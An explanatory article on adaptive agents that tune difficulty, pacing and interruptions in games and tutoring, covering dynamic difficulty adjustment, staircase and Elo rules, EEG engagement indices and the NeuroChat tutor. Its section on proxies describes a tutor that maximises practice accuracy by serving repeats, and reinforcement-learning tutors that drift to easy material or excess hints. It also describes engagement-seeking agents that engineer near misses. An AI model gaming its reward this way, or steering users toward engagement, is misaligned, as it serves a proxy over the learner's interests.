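# Adaptive AI agents that manage difficulty, pacing and attention, and the risks of optimising for engagement or a psychological state

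## What is an adaptive agent that manages a person's state?

An adaptive agent is a computer system that observes a person and changes a task, a medium or a conversation in real time to bring that person to a chosen state or behaviour. Arcade games contained simple ones in the 1970s. Teaching software, social media feeds, meditation apps and chatbots now contain more elaborate ones, designed to produce outcomes ranging from a steady rate of correct answers to concentration, calm or another visit the next day. An agent cannot observe concentration or calm directly, so it relies on things it can measure, such as errors, clicks or electrical activity at the scalp. Many of the problems with adaptive agents arise when these measurements don't match the person's state.

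In some levels of Crash Bandicoot, a series of platform games that the studio Naughty Dog made in the late 1990s, the player runs from a rolling boulder. Weaker players kept dying there, and TV Tropes' *Dynamic Difficulty* quotes the developers explaining that they slowed the boulder a little after each death. A player who died a lot elsewhere started the next round with an extra hit point, and after too many deaths a fruit crate became a continue point, where the player could resume. The motto was "help weaker players without changing the game for the better players". Andy Gavin, a programmer on the series, wrote in a blog post quoted in SVG's *Games You Didn't Know Featured Dynamic Difficulty* that the team called this dynamic difficulty adjustment, or DDA, which is also the name researchers use.

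The boulder is the visible end of a control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring, comparing with a target, changing something and measuring again. Its parts are:

- the signal, which is the raw measurement (deaths on this stretch);
- the estimate, a guess from the signal about something hidden (how far the player's skill falls short of the level);
- the target, the condition the designers want (the player gets through in the end);
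- the decision rule, which turns the gap between estimate and target into an action (after many deaths, slow the boulder a little);
- the lever, the thing the rule may change (the boulder's speed).

The player then runs again and supplies a new signal. A menu offering "easy", "medium" and "hard" also has a lever, but it is not an adaptive agent because the player does the measuring and deciding.

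The estimate can be based on very little information. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026), a history of adaptive training systems, illustrates the drill programs of the 1970s with a rule that reduces the presentation speed by 20% if accuracy drops below 70%. Such a program slows down both for a pupil who misread the question and for a pupil who never learned to carry the one, because both give wrong answers. The paper therefore distinguishes adaptivity, the ability to change what happens during a session, from instructional intelligence, the ability to work out why the learner is struggling, which a loop can run without.

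### Three kinds of target

A performance target is a result on the task, such as answering 70% of questions correctly. A psychological target is a condition of the person, such as focus, calm or flow (full absorption in an activity). A behavioural target is something the person does with the product, such as spending time on it, returning to it or making purchases. An agent can use the same loop for all three types of target.

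Suppose a player has just failed one level of a puzzle game six times in ten minutes. Three agents see this same signal and can make the same changes to the game, but they have different targets. The first aims for a 70% success rate, so it makes the level easier because the player's rate is zero. The second aims for flow, which is harder because both frustrated and happily absorbed players can retry quickly, and it should leave the level alone if the player is absorbed. The third aims for a return visit tomorrow, so it estimates the chance that the player will give up the game for good. It might make the level easier, offer a gift, or let the player come within one move of winning if past data show that near misses bring people back.

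The targets can also move in opposite directions. In an experiment with a tile-matching game, Guo's doctoral dissertation, *Reframing Game Difficulty in Player-Game Interaction* (2024), found that objectively harder levels worsened players' experience and lowered their belief in their own ability, but raised their engagement. Engagement here has the psychological sense of mental involvement. A designer would therefore make that game harder to increase involvement, but easier to improve players' experience or confidence.

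Whether a target serves the user therefore depends largely on who picks it and why. A 70% success rate serves a pupil if pupils learn well at that rate. More time spent serves a company that sells advertising, but it serves the user only to the extent that the extra time is worthwhile. The kind of target alone does not determine whom it serves. Someone who installs a meditation app to sit for ten minutes a day has chosen a behavioural target for herself, and a shop might want its customers calm for its own reasons.

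Better learning methods do not remove the need to choose what an agent should adapt to. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions maximise a number called the reward. Tripathi and Kapralos write that reinforcement learning "answers how to adapt but not what to adapt to".

### Flow theory and its evidence

Flow has influenced game design far more than any other psychological target. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why people put great effort into activities that bring no outside reward, such as chess or rock climbing. The usual diagram has skill along the bottom and challenge up the side, with a diagonal band called the flow channel running from the lower left to upper right. People become anxious above the band, where challenge exceeds skill, and bored below it, where skill exceeds challenge.

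The diagram also has a story about time in it. A beginner on an easy climbing wall may be inside the band. After a month of practice she has moved to the right while the wall has stayed where it was, and the same wall bores her. Any fixed difficulty goes stale in this way, which is the main argument for adjusting it during use. (Later versions of the model are stricter: a low challenge that matches a low skill no longer counts, and both have to be high.)

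*The challenge–skill balance and antecedents of flow* (Fong et al., 2014) pooled 28 studies and found a moderate relationship between flow and the balance of challenge and skill. The relationship between that balance and intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, was smaller. Psychologists commonly call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, and at that size balance would account for roughly 9% of the variation in flow. Clear goals and a sense of control were also robust contributors to flow. An agent that changes the rules mid-game without telling the player could plausibly damage the sense of control while improving the balance.

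That average is less encouraging for adaptive agents once it is broken down. Fong and colleagues found weaker correlations in education and at work, when researchers questioned people at moments during their ordinary day, and for flow as a passing state rather than a lasting disposition. A control loop tries to adjust passing states, and classrooms are one of the main places where people want to use one.

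Some researchers had also defined flow as a combination of challenge and skill, which makes it impossible to test whether flow depends on their balance. Engeser and Rheinberg (2008), in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance*, measured the components of the experience separately in three studies. They found only partial support for the claim that flow depends substantially on balance, and the strength of the link varied with how important people thought the activity was. A level of challenge that absorbs someone in a casual game may therefore affect them differently in an exam.

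Game designers mostly went ahead regardless. Guo, Thawonmas and Ren (2024) reviewed the literature in *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design* and objected to the field's "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory". Guo argues that the concept is ambiguous and that researchers can measure flow with questionnaires but have no reliable objective way to detect it, so designers cannot reliably check whether a system that aims for flow has produced it. Designers instead define "balance" as a success rate, which several studies set at 50%, although other researchers doubt that winning half the time is what balance means. Players also differ in what they want. Several studies found that people preferred easy games to balanced ones, while another found that experienced players opposed having challenges removed.

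Giving each player a different set point could answer the objection about preferences, but then the player's preference determines the difficulty, and flow theory contributes little beyond the vocabulary. The objection about translating flow into a success rate seems more damaging, because it means that many systems described as aiming at flow have actually been aiming at a performance target. Guo does grant that substantial evidence supports using the flow channel to prevent extremely bad experiences. The diagram therefore seems useful for keeping people away from its two far corners, but a poor guide to the best point in between.

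Guo and colleagues instead propose starting from the goal of the particular game, such as entertainment or training, and treating DDA as a tool for controlling difficulty to serve that goal. In Guo's version, the agent collects data on both objective difficulty, which is how the player's skill meets the demands of the task, and subjective difficulty, which is how hard the player finds it. An experiment in the dissertation found that the two matched only partially, so even an accurate count of a player's deaths may not show how hard the level felt to them.

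### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A success rate that stands in for flow is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Every adaptive agent with a psychological target needs a proxy, and so does any tutor that aims at understanding. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking the thing it stands for once someone optimises it.

In a hypothetical example, a tutor sets ten practice questions a day and can choose between new problems and repeats. Pupils get 50% of new problems right, and each one adds 2 points to their score on a later test. They get 95% of repeats right, and each one adds 0.2 points.

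| Daily mix | Practice accuracy | Gain on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 new, 5 repeats | 72.5% | 11 points |
| 10 repeats | 95% | 2 points |
| 10 new | 50% | 20 points |

As long as every pupil gets the same five-and-five mix, accuracy may be a good proxy for learning, since pupils who answer more questions correctly probably understand more. But if the agent chooses the mix and is rewarded for accuracy, it switches to ten repeats. The accuracy shown on the dashboard then rises from 72.5% to 95%, while learning falls by more than four fifths.

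The outcome here depends on whether the agent maximises the proxy or holds it at a set level. With a target of about 70%, the same tutor would stop at four or five repeats out of ten, and the pupil would still gain between 11 and 13 points. A set point limits how far the agent can exploit a bad proxy, but the proxy is still bad. The pupil in this example would learn most at 50%, and the tutor could not discover that from the accuracy figures.

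Tripathi and Kapralos describe the same failure in reinforcement learning, where an agent may learn to present similar scenarios repeatedly because pattern matching produces high scores. They add two related failures. If the reward includes completion or time on task, the agent may come to favour easier and more entertaining material. If it includes immediate success, the agent may give so many hints that learners succeed only with them. All three are warnings about what can happen when the reward is badly chosen. How often deployed tutors behave this way is a separate, empirical question.

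### From score curves to generated levels

The loop is much older than the learning methods. In Midway's arcade game Gun Fight (1975), the player who had just been shot got a new object, such as a cactus, to hide behind. In 1982 the game designer Chris Crawford set out a performance target in the magazine *Byte*, writing that a typical player's score should rise smoothly over time. He added that the computer would ideally recognise proficient play and introduce the advanced features by itself.

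NASA researchers wanted to judge whether designs for automated flight decks suited human abilities. Pope, Bartolome and Bogart (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, described a loop that read a person's brain waves through scalp electrodes and changed the mix of manual and automated work. Under negative feedback, the loop brought back manual work when the person's involvement fell, which should raise involvement again. Under positive feedback, it did the opposite and pushed involvement further in the direction it was already moving.

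Comparing negative and positive feedback tested whether an index reflects involvement in the task. If it does, the system should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback. Pope and colleagues ranked several candidate indices by how clearly they showed this pattern. The best was the ratio of beta power to alpha plus theta power, now often called the EEG engagement index. Few later systems have tested their proxies as directly.

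Work on games then refined the decision rule. Hunicke and Chapman's *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (2004) proposed a probabilistic method, on the premise that games bore people when too easy and frustrate them when too hard. Left 4 Dead, a cooperative zombie shooter from 2008, managed pacing as well as difficulty. Its "AI Director" monitored how the group was doing and sent a horde if the players stayed in one place too long. In the 2010s, learning platforms such as Duolingo and Khan Academy gathered far more data but, according to Tripathi and Kapralos, used it mainly for periodic updates and much less to change a lesson while the learner was in it.

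Unlike the older systems, an agent built on a language model can write new material on the spot. Naughty Dog's designers had to decide in advance what could slow down or turn into a continue point. A student project at the University of Gothenburg, *Using generative AI for dynamic difficulty adjustment to maximize player flow*, put generative AI in charge of difficulty in a shooter but kept the old target of flow. This freedom caused problems for developers who took part in *Large Language Models in Game Development* (2026). They had to make repeated adjustments to keep the difficulty curve coherent, and when the outcome of play depended on generated content, a wrong output made the game seem unfair.

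*Beyond Asking* (2026) tests a more complete version, in which a language model infers a player's profile from behaviour and a generated level then adapts to that profile. The players were bots at five skill levels. Because players die less often on an easier level whether or not the profile is right, the experiment also included uniform difficulty, a deliberately mismatched profile and plain easing. Bots survived four of five runs with either the inferred or the true profile, three with plain easing and two with uniform difficulty. The inferred profile was still the less accurate guide, since only the true profile hit the "flow band" for the mid-level and expert bots.

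One run per bot on a single level is weak evidence, and bots don't experience flow. The band is a range on a scoring scale, so it is an even less direct proxy for flow. The novice bot died under every condition, including the one that used its true profile, because even the easiest level the generator could assemble was too hard for it.

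## How does the agent choose difficulty, pacing and interruptions?

The simplest decision rules need only a person's last two answers, while the most elaborate need records from thousands of other people. The extra information can help, but a more complex rule usually depends on more assumptions about the person, and a wrong one is harder to notice.

### Staircase rules

Hearing researchers use staircase rules to find the faintest sound a listener can detect, without spending most of the test on sounds much too loud or too quiet. Applied to a lesson, a common version makes the next question one step harder after two right answers in a row and one step easier after any wrong answer.

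This rule settles at a success rate of about 71%. If a pupil answers correctly with probability p at the current level, the next move is upwards with probability p² and downwards otherwise. The two moves balance when p² = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.707. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) lists the equivalent figures for other rules: 50% if moving up requires one correct answer, 79% if it requires three in a row and 84% if it requires four. A designer can therefore set the target success rate by choosing the length of the run.

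The only assumption Levitt treats as essential is that success becomes more likely as the task gets easier. An agent using the rule needs to know only the order of the levels, not how hard each one is. In teaching, even the order may differ between pupils, since one may find fractions easier than decimals and another the opposite.

Step size is also hard to choose, because large steps keep jumping over the right level and small ones take many questions to reach it, especially from a bad starting point. Levitt recommends starting with large steps and shrinking them. That suits a hearing test, since the listener's hearing stays much the same for half an hour. But a pupil should be improving, and steps that keep shrinking eventually become too small to keep up with her improvement.

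Guessing also distorts the target. On true-or-false questions, a rule that aims for 50% correct answers makes the questions harder until the pupil is guessing at random. Even with a 71% target, a pupil who guesses whenever she doesn't know the answer needs to know only about 41% of the answers.

### Rules written for a particular game

Hamlet, a system that Hunicke and Chapman built into the engine of the shooter Half-Life, tries to predict a player's failure instead of reacting to it as a staircase does. It models the player's health and ammunition as stock, using inventory theory, the mathematics businesses use to avoid running out of goods.

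Hamlet tracks how much damage the player takes and uses a bell curve to estimate the total damage over the next stretch of play. Suppose a player has 45 health points and loses 3 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Over the next 12 seconds, the expected loss is 36 points, and the standard deviation, which grows with the square root of time, is about 14. The chance of losing all 45 points is therefore about 26%. A health pack worth 15 points would cut that chance to about 4%.

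Hunicke and Chapman wanted Hamlet to step in when a player was "flailing", meaning that she kept drifting towards shortages she couldn't recover from, and not after a single bad forecast. Their "comfort zone" policy is meant to keep health around 50%, with occasional dips to 25%, while a "discomfort zone" policy for experienced players keeps it at 15 or 20% most of the time. Hamlet can weaken enemies who are already attacking, which works at once but may look strange. It can also change enemies who have yet to appear, which players are less likely to notice, but the effect is harder to predict.

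Hunicke and Chapman's bell curve depends on the assumption that being hit at one moment doesn't change the chance of being hit at the next. This is usually false in shooters, because hits in a firefight come in clusters. Heavy losses are therefore more common than the curve implies, and Hamlet would tend to underestimate the danger when it matters most. Their 2004 paper contains a plan to test the system on players wearing heart-rate monitors, but no results.

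Left 4 Dead's AI Director has a different aim, which is to vary the tension. Booth, in *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, a presentation from the game's developer, Valve, describes how the Director gives each of the four players a score for "emotional intensity". The score rises when zombies injure the player, in proportion to the damage, and when a zombie dies nearby. It decays over time, except while zombies are attacking that player. The Director uses the highest of the four scores to move through a cycle:

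- **Build-up:** the full population of threats appears until the score crosses a peak threshold.
- **Peak:** the full population continues for another 3 to 5 seconds.
- **Fade:** the Director stops sending major threats and waits for the score to fall, so that a long fight doesn't use up the rest period.
- **Rest:** threats stay minimal for 30 to 45 seconds, or until the team has travelled far enough, and then build-up begins again.

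Booth took this rhythm from Counter-Strike, a team shooter in which quiet stretches alternate with sudden combat. Constant fighting tires players and long inactivity bores them. The cycle does not affect boss encounters, because removing them changed the overall pacing too much.

The intensity score is based on a designer's guess about which events excite people. An expert who calmly shoots ten zombies at close range gets a high score, while a nervous beginner hiding in a corner may get a low one. Because the Director acts on the highest score, one struggling player causes a lull for three teammates who may not want it.

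### Skill ratings

Hamlet and the Director both depend on detailed knowledge of one game. A skill rating system is easier to adapt to other activities. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives every player a number and predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' numbers. A teaching program can treat a question as an opponent that the pupil beats by answering correctly.

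If the pupil's skill is S and the question's difficulty is D, the predicted chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − S)/400)). The agent can turn this formula round to find the difficulty that gives the success rate it wants:

D = S − 400 · log10(p / (1 − p))

For a pupil with a skill of 1500 and a target of 0.7, this gives 1500 − 400 · log10(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1353, so the agent looks for a question rated near 1353. It then updates the pupil's skill by K times the difference between the result (1 or 0) and the prediction. With K = 32, a failure lowers her skill by 32 × 0.7 = 22.4 points to about 1478, and the next question should be near 1330. A success would have raised it by 9.6 points. If she succeeds 70% of the time, her skill rating stays the same on average.

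The constant K sets how fast the agent updates the pupil's rating. If her real skill is 1700 but the agent starts her at 1500, she at first gets about 88% of the questions right, and her rating rises by just under 6 points per question on average. Closing half the gap takes about 22 questions. Doubling K roughly halves that number, but one careless mistake then lowers her rating by 45 points.

The agent is therefore worse at choosing difficulty for new users. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026), a paper on opponents for board games, makes the same point about matchmaking, which pairs players of similar skill. Matchmaking needs a history of games, so it serves newcomers badly. Questions need ratings too, and a new question has none until enough people have tried it.

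A single number can also hide a bad match. A pupil who is strong in algebra and weak in geometry gets a rating somewhere between the two. Her algebra questions are then too easy and her geometry questions too hard, even though her overall success rate may be exactly 70%.

### Learned policies

Software can also learn the decision rule, or policy, from results. Dynamic scripting does this only partly, because designers still decide everything a computer-controlled character can do. They write a library of behaviours for the character, and the software learns how often to use each one (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020, *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*).

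A bandit is a learning method named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. It repeatedly chooses among a few options, observes a reward and gradually favours the option that has produced the best rewards, while still trying the others occasionally. A tutor could use one to choose between two styles of hint, with a correct next answer as the reward.

It takes many trials to detect a small difference between hints. A conventional statistical test (5% significance, 80% power) needs about 1,250 trials of each hint to distinguish one that works 70% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. One pupil who sees 20 hints a day would need about four months, and she would have changed by then. Designers can pool data from many pupils, but the bandit then finds the hint that suits the average pupil, unless it also accounts for how pupils differ.

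A simple bandit also ignores how its choice affects later ones, which reinforcement learning can take into account. Tripathi and Kapralos give the example of deciding when to offer a hint and when to let a learner struggle productively. Withholding the hint may lead to a wrong answer now but a more independent pupil next week, and an agent can learn to make that trade if its reward includes next week's performance. The main challenge is choosing the reward. Electronic Arts, for example, has used difficulty adjustment to increase engagement in the product sense, but a similar method could serve a different goal.

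Learning from scratch with each new person is rarely practical. According to Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, general reinforcement learning methods for games typically need tens of thousands of matches. The alternative is to train a very strong player in advance and then find a way to make it play a close game.

### Opponents that aim for a close game

AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, combines a neural network that estimates who is winning with a search that simulates possible continuations. *AlphaDDA* (Fujita, 2021) makes the strength of play depend on that estimate, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

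One version of AlphaDDA changes the number of simulations it runs per move. With Fujita's settings for Connect4, a game of lining up four discs, it runs the full 200 in an even position, 64 when its recent estimates average 0.5, and 7 when they average 1. Another version randomly switches off parts of the network, and a third gives priority to moves that bring the position back towards balance.

AlphaDDA needs no information about the opponent beyond the board, but it needs accurate estimates. It also responds to the position, which depends only partly on skill, so a strong player who makes one blunder gets the same help as a weak player who has played badly throughout.

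Fujita tested AlphaDDA against other programs and tuned its settings to even out wins and losses. AlphaDDA balanced its play against all of them except one that moved at random. It was too strong for that opponent even at its weakest, so the difficulty adjustment had reached its limit, as it did for the novice bot in *Beyond Asking*.

The first version of Minibal picks the move whose expected result is closest to zero, rather than the move with the best prospects, as an ordinary search does. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tried it in seven board games, giving it strong evaluation functions and its opponents weak ones. It lost 69% of its games and won about 1%. The suspected reason is that it too often chose positions in which it was slightly behind, and the opponent went on to win from many of them.

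The revised version aims for the smallest possible advantage. At 20 seconds per move, it won 21% of games, drew 54% and lost 24%, compared with a 95% win rate for an ordinary search. These results are close to even on average, but a player who dislikes draws may not consider that a good match. Against a much weaker program, it still finished well ahead, scoring 38 on a scale where 0 is even and 100 means winning every game.

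This version may also pass up an obvious win because a narrower one is available, which a person could easily find patronising. Requiring it to take any win its search has already proved moved the average from −3 to about +10 on the same scale. Neither Minibal nor AlphaDDA has results from games against people, so the evidence covers only how close the scores are, and it is unknown whether people enjoy the games or learn from them.

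### Language models that change explanations and stories

A tutor built on a language model can change its tone, its examples and the depth of its explanations. NeuroChat, a chatbot tutor, does this in response to brain signals. A language-model tutor can also read a pupil's explanation of her answer, which often reveals the cause of a mistake, whereas the drill programs of the 1970s could only count mistakes.

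Tripathi and Kapralos point out two weaknesses of using a language model on its own. It keeps no lasting record of what a learner has mastered, so every reply can be good while the lesson as a whole makes no progress. Small changes in the wording of its input can also produce substantially different replies, so two pupils with the same misunderstanding may get different help without a good teaching reason.

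Using ordinary rules to make the decisions seems to help a good deal. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a coaching agent that guides players through a series of competitive matches. Its advice matched the real state of the game in 20% of 200 logged sessions with prompting alone, 26.5% when it could call software tools, and 83.5% when rules working on structured game data controlled the decisions that depended on the state of play. The rule-based version also began its replies in 1.5 seconds, compared with 6.1 seconds for the tool-using version.

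Stories pose a similar problem. Luo and colleagues describe a study in which 28 people played Minecraft for half an hour with two characters run by GPT-4. Players sometimes had to tell the characters about things the characters couldn't see, and only 25% completed the whole quest. A character that adapts its conversation fluently to a player can still be a poor partner if it can't perceive their shared world.

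### When to interrupt, prompt or suggest rest

The methods described so far change a task that already has the person's attention. An agent can also try to direct that attention by interrupting, staying silent or suggesting a break. Timing matters more here, because a useful prompt at the wrong moment may do more harm than no prompt.

Deshmukh (2025), in *Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity*, proposes an assistant for professionals with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It would run on the user's own device and track tab switches, changes of application and idle time to infer whether attention had drifted. It would respond with a quiet question, a gentle spoken nudge or "body doubling", a simulation of someone working alongside the user. In a survey of about 25 people with ADHD, several preferred prompts that responded to their own rhythms over prompts on a timer. Their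 preference is a reason to try the design, but it is not evidence that the nudges improve anyone's work.

Behavioural signals of attention are ambiguous. Someone who switches tabs every ten seconds may be distracted or comparing sources, and someone who hasn't touched the keyboard for five minutes may be daydreaming or reading. For much of the day people don't need a prompt, so false alarms add up quickly.

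Suppose an assistant checks the user's attention 96 times, every five minutes over an eight-hour day, and the user has drifted off at 10% of those checks. If the detector catches 80% of those moments and wrongly flags 20% of the others, the assistant sends about 8 useful nudges and 17 mistaken ones. About two thirds of its interruptions therefore break into work that was going well. The agent could require stronger evidence before interrupting, though it would then miss more drift. It could also hold a prompt until the user finishes a paragraph or closes a document. The Director's fade phase similarly delays the rest period until a natural break in the fighting.

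An agent can plan rest from the start. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend breaks between challenges so that a game doesn't overwhelm its players, and say that alternating challenges and breaks keeps people playing. A break that relieves the player may therefore also lengthen the session. Similarly, a prompt that catches someone's attention well can bring them back to their own work or, if it is a notification designed to increase engagement, to an app they had put away.

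Adaptive music is a gentler intervention because it doesn't have to interrupt the work. An agent that plays music for focus might lower the volume, drop the vocals or hold the tempo steady when its estimate of concentration falls. Its signals are no clearer than those of the ADHD assistant, and any effect is likely to be slow and small compared with the effects of the task, tiredness or caffeine. If typing speeds up a minute after the music changes, the agent can't tell whether the music helped or the user reached an easier paragraph. To find out, it would have to leave the music unchanged on some randomly chosen occasions and compare the results.

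### Oscillation and delay

Many adaptive agents alternately overshoot and undershoot their target difficulty. *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020) describes this as one of the largest challenges of dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA). An adjustment has to be large enough to affect the player, so it tends to move the difficulty past the best setting, and the next adjustment moves it back.

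Delay makes the swings worse. Suppose the best difficulty for a player is 50 and the game starts at 70. The agent corrects the difficulty after each level, but it has to prepare levels in advance, so each correction uses the error from one level earlier. The table compares an agent that corrects by the whole error with one that corrects by a quarter of it.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
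|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole error | 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Quarter of the error | 70 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 51 |

The bolder agent reaches 50 at level 3 but overshoots, because it is still correcting an error that no longer exists. It repeats this cycle forever, so the player alternates between levels that are far too hard and far too easy. The cautious agent takes longer but settles.

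Real systems have delays of this kind. Luo and colleagues describe a match-three puzzle game on Google Play that kept three generated levels in reserve to cover slow network connections. The reserve keeps players from waiting, but a level made in advance can't reflect what the player has done since. Hamlet has a similar lag when it changes enemies who have yet to appear. Hunicke and Chapman warned that this could force further corrections in a "spiraling loop".

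Averaging over several answers also adds delay, but without it the tutor would react to chance variation. A pupil whose real success rate is exactly 70% will get two or fewer right out of five about 16% of the time. A tutor that eases off whenever this happens will often be responding to chance. Waiting for twenty answers would remove most of these false alarms, but a pupil who really is stuck would get no help until after the twentieth question.

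Sepulveda and colleagues suggest several ways to make the agent's adjustments more stable. A designer can accept a range around the target, such as 0.4 to 0.6 when the ideal is 0.5, limit the size and number of changes, and set a minimum time between them. Early changes should be quick, since the agent has little information about a new player, and later changes should be smaller and less frequent. Making changes only between levels keeps the current challenge stable, but Luo and colleagues note that adjusting during play responds faster.

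### Players who fail on purpose

Levitt noticed in 1971 that people who realise a staircase is in use can anticipate it and adjust their answers. People playing games have a motive to do this. Engadget's *'Resident Evil 4' secretly adjusted its difficulty for you* (2015) describes how enemies in the horror game became more aggressive and did more damage when the player was advancing easily. The game didn't announce this, but players worked it out.

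Resident Evil 4 stores its hidden difficulty as a number between 1000 and 10999, according to *IgorOliveira666's GC Resident Evil 4 "grenades only for enemies" in 2:12:05.52*. In this tool-assisted run, IgorOliveira666 used software to plan every input and finished the game while killing enemies only with grenades. He watched the difficulty number throughout and deliberately took damage dozens of times to keep it low, because otherwise killing the bosses would have taken more grenades than he could collect.

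A person can do this without reading the game's memory. Under the two-successes rule, a pupil who repeatedly gets two questions right and then deliberately gets the third wrong goes up one step and back down, so she can stay at a comfortable level indefinitely. Under the Elo rule with a 70% target, a pupil who could answer everything can hold her rating steady by failing three questions in ten. In general, if an agent adjusts difficulty to maintain a success rate, a person can keep the difficulty constant by failing at the rate the target implies, and the tutor's records will show a success rate on target.

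How much this matters depends on what the adaptation is for. The Resident Evil player wanted an easier game and got one without harming anyone. A pupil who gets easier work the same way misses the lesson, and a player who loses on purpose to face weaker human opponents spoils the game for them.

Designers can make it harder for people to lower the difficulty by failing on purpose. Levitt ran two staircases at once and switched between them at random, which makes the next step harder to predict. An agent can also lower the difficulty more slowly than it raises it, or check for wrong answers to questions much easier than ones the person has just got right. But each of these measures also delays help for someone who is really struggling, because a tired pupil and one who is pretending can give the same answers. In a game, an openly available easy setting removes much of the motive to pretend,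 because the player can select it directly.

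## How does the agent estimate attention, effort or mood?

Answers alone don't show whether a student is tired or pretending, so researchers have added eye-trackers, wristbands and brain-sensing headsets to better estimate the student's state. These devices provide more information, but they still record physical signals, such as pupil width or voltage on the scalp.

### What each signal measures

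| Signal | What the device records | What designers infer | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and response times | Answers and the delay before them | Skill, effort, attention | Guessing, a misread question, a slow connection |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point and how they move | Attention, mental load | A busier screen, or staring at a word while thinking of lunch |
| Pupil size | Diameter | Mental effort, arousal | A change in the light |
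| Heart rate | Pulses of blood, or the heart's electrical signal | Stress, effort | Coffee, standing up |
| Skin conductance | How easily the skin carries a tiny current, which depends on sweat | Arousal | A warm room |
| Brain waves (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp | Attention, workload | Blinks, a clenched jaw, head movement |
| Face and voice | Muscle movements; pitch, loudness and speed | Emotion | Politeness, bright sunlight, a cold |
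| Typed text | Words, typing speed, corrections | Mood, understanding | Irony, habit, a small keyboard |

Errors and response times are very easy to collect. But Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni (2025) object in *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* that rules based on them react only after the person has failed or stalled, and can miss how much effort a good performance takes. Two people can both get 70% of their answers right while one is relaxed and the other is close to giving up.

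Heart rate and skin conductance mostly track arousal, the body's general level of activation, which rises with both fear and excitement. Flow is especially hard to detect this way because it seems to occur at moderate arousal. *Exploring Flow in Real-World Knowledge Work Using Discreet cEEGrid Sensors* (Knierim, Stano and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual finding as an inverted U, with less flow at both low and high arousal. An agent would therefore need to know what level is moderate for each person.

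A designer can sometimes avoid estimating a mental state. Szczepaniak and colleagues mention a virtual-reality game that offered a hint when the player had looked at one object for too long. Timing the player's gaze with an eye-tracker doesn't distinguish confusion from curiosity, but an unneeded hint does little harm.

### The EEG engagement index

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce at the scalp. Software splits the recording into frequency bands and measures the power in each. The usual bands are theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). The engagement index from NASA's flight-deck research combines them:

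E = β / (α + θ)

*NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reasoning for estimating concentration from EEG. Beta power is associated with active concentration, alpha with relaxation and theta with fatigue, so a high ratio of beta to combined alpha and theta power should mean that the person is concentrating.

Theta is the weak point in this reasoning. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, early studies found that theta at the front of the head rises as a task gets harder, while alpha towards the back falls. Researchers therefore also use the ratio of theta to alpha as a measure of workload. Suppose that a person's beta, alpha and theta powers are 6, 8 and 4, which gives E = 6/12 = 0.5. The task then becomes harder, theta rises to 7 and alpha falls to 5. E is still 6/12, although the workload ratio has gone from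 0.5 to 1.4. (This simplifies a little, since the workload ratio takes its two bands from different parts of the head.)

The pattern also varies between tasks. The same review describes a study in which memorising more material lowered alpha and left theta unchanged, while a harder recognition task raised theta and left alpha unchanged. The engagement index would rise in the first case and fall in the second, although both tasks became harder.

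*Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* lists focused attention, vigilance and mental workload among the things researchers have used the index to measure. It also cites a study in real aircraft in which the index rose and pilots missed more of the test sounds when flying conditions were difficult. The pilots may well have been absorbed in flying when their scores were high, but they were not alert to everything around them. An agent that used the score to time its warnings could therefore choose a bad moment.

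Systems that use the same formula may also apply it to different data. The usual version combines signals from four electrodes at the top and back of the head. NeuroChat's headband has its electrodes on the forehead and behind the ears, and its software counts 11 to 20 cycles a second as beta. The NASA team's original test of the index therefore supports NeuroChat's version only indirectly.

### NeuroChat step by step

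NeuroChat is a chatbot tutor that Baradari and colleagues built at the MIT Media Lab around GPT-4-turbo, a language model from OpenAI. It works like this:

1. The learner puts on a Muse 2, a consumer headband that records four channels through dry electrodes and sends them to a web page.
2. She relaxes for two minutes, then spends two minutes on word association, where each word must start with the last letter of the one before ("elephant", "tiger"). The lowest and highest values of E in these four minutes become her personal limits.
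3. While she reads the chatbot's reply, the page updates E every second, averaging over the previous 15 seconds to smooth out brief fluctuations.
4. The page rescales the result to her limits: normalised score = (E − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). If E is 0.5 and her limits are 0.3 and 0.8, the score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
5. When she starts typing, the page freezes the score. The designers want her reaction to the last reply, and typing disturbs the recording.
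6. The page adds the score to her message without showing it to her. Standing instructions tell the language model how to interpret the number, and the model adapts the depth, format and style of its answer.

The limits strongly affect the score, and each depends on a single extreme value. If the learner clenches her jaw during the word game and the muscle activity raises her maximum to 1.3, the same E of 0.5 gives a score of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Calibration also didn't make people's scores fully comparable, since differences between participants still accounted for 36.5% of the variation.

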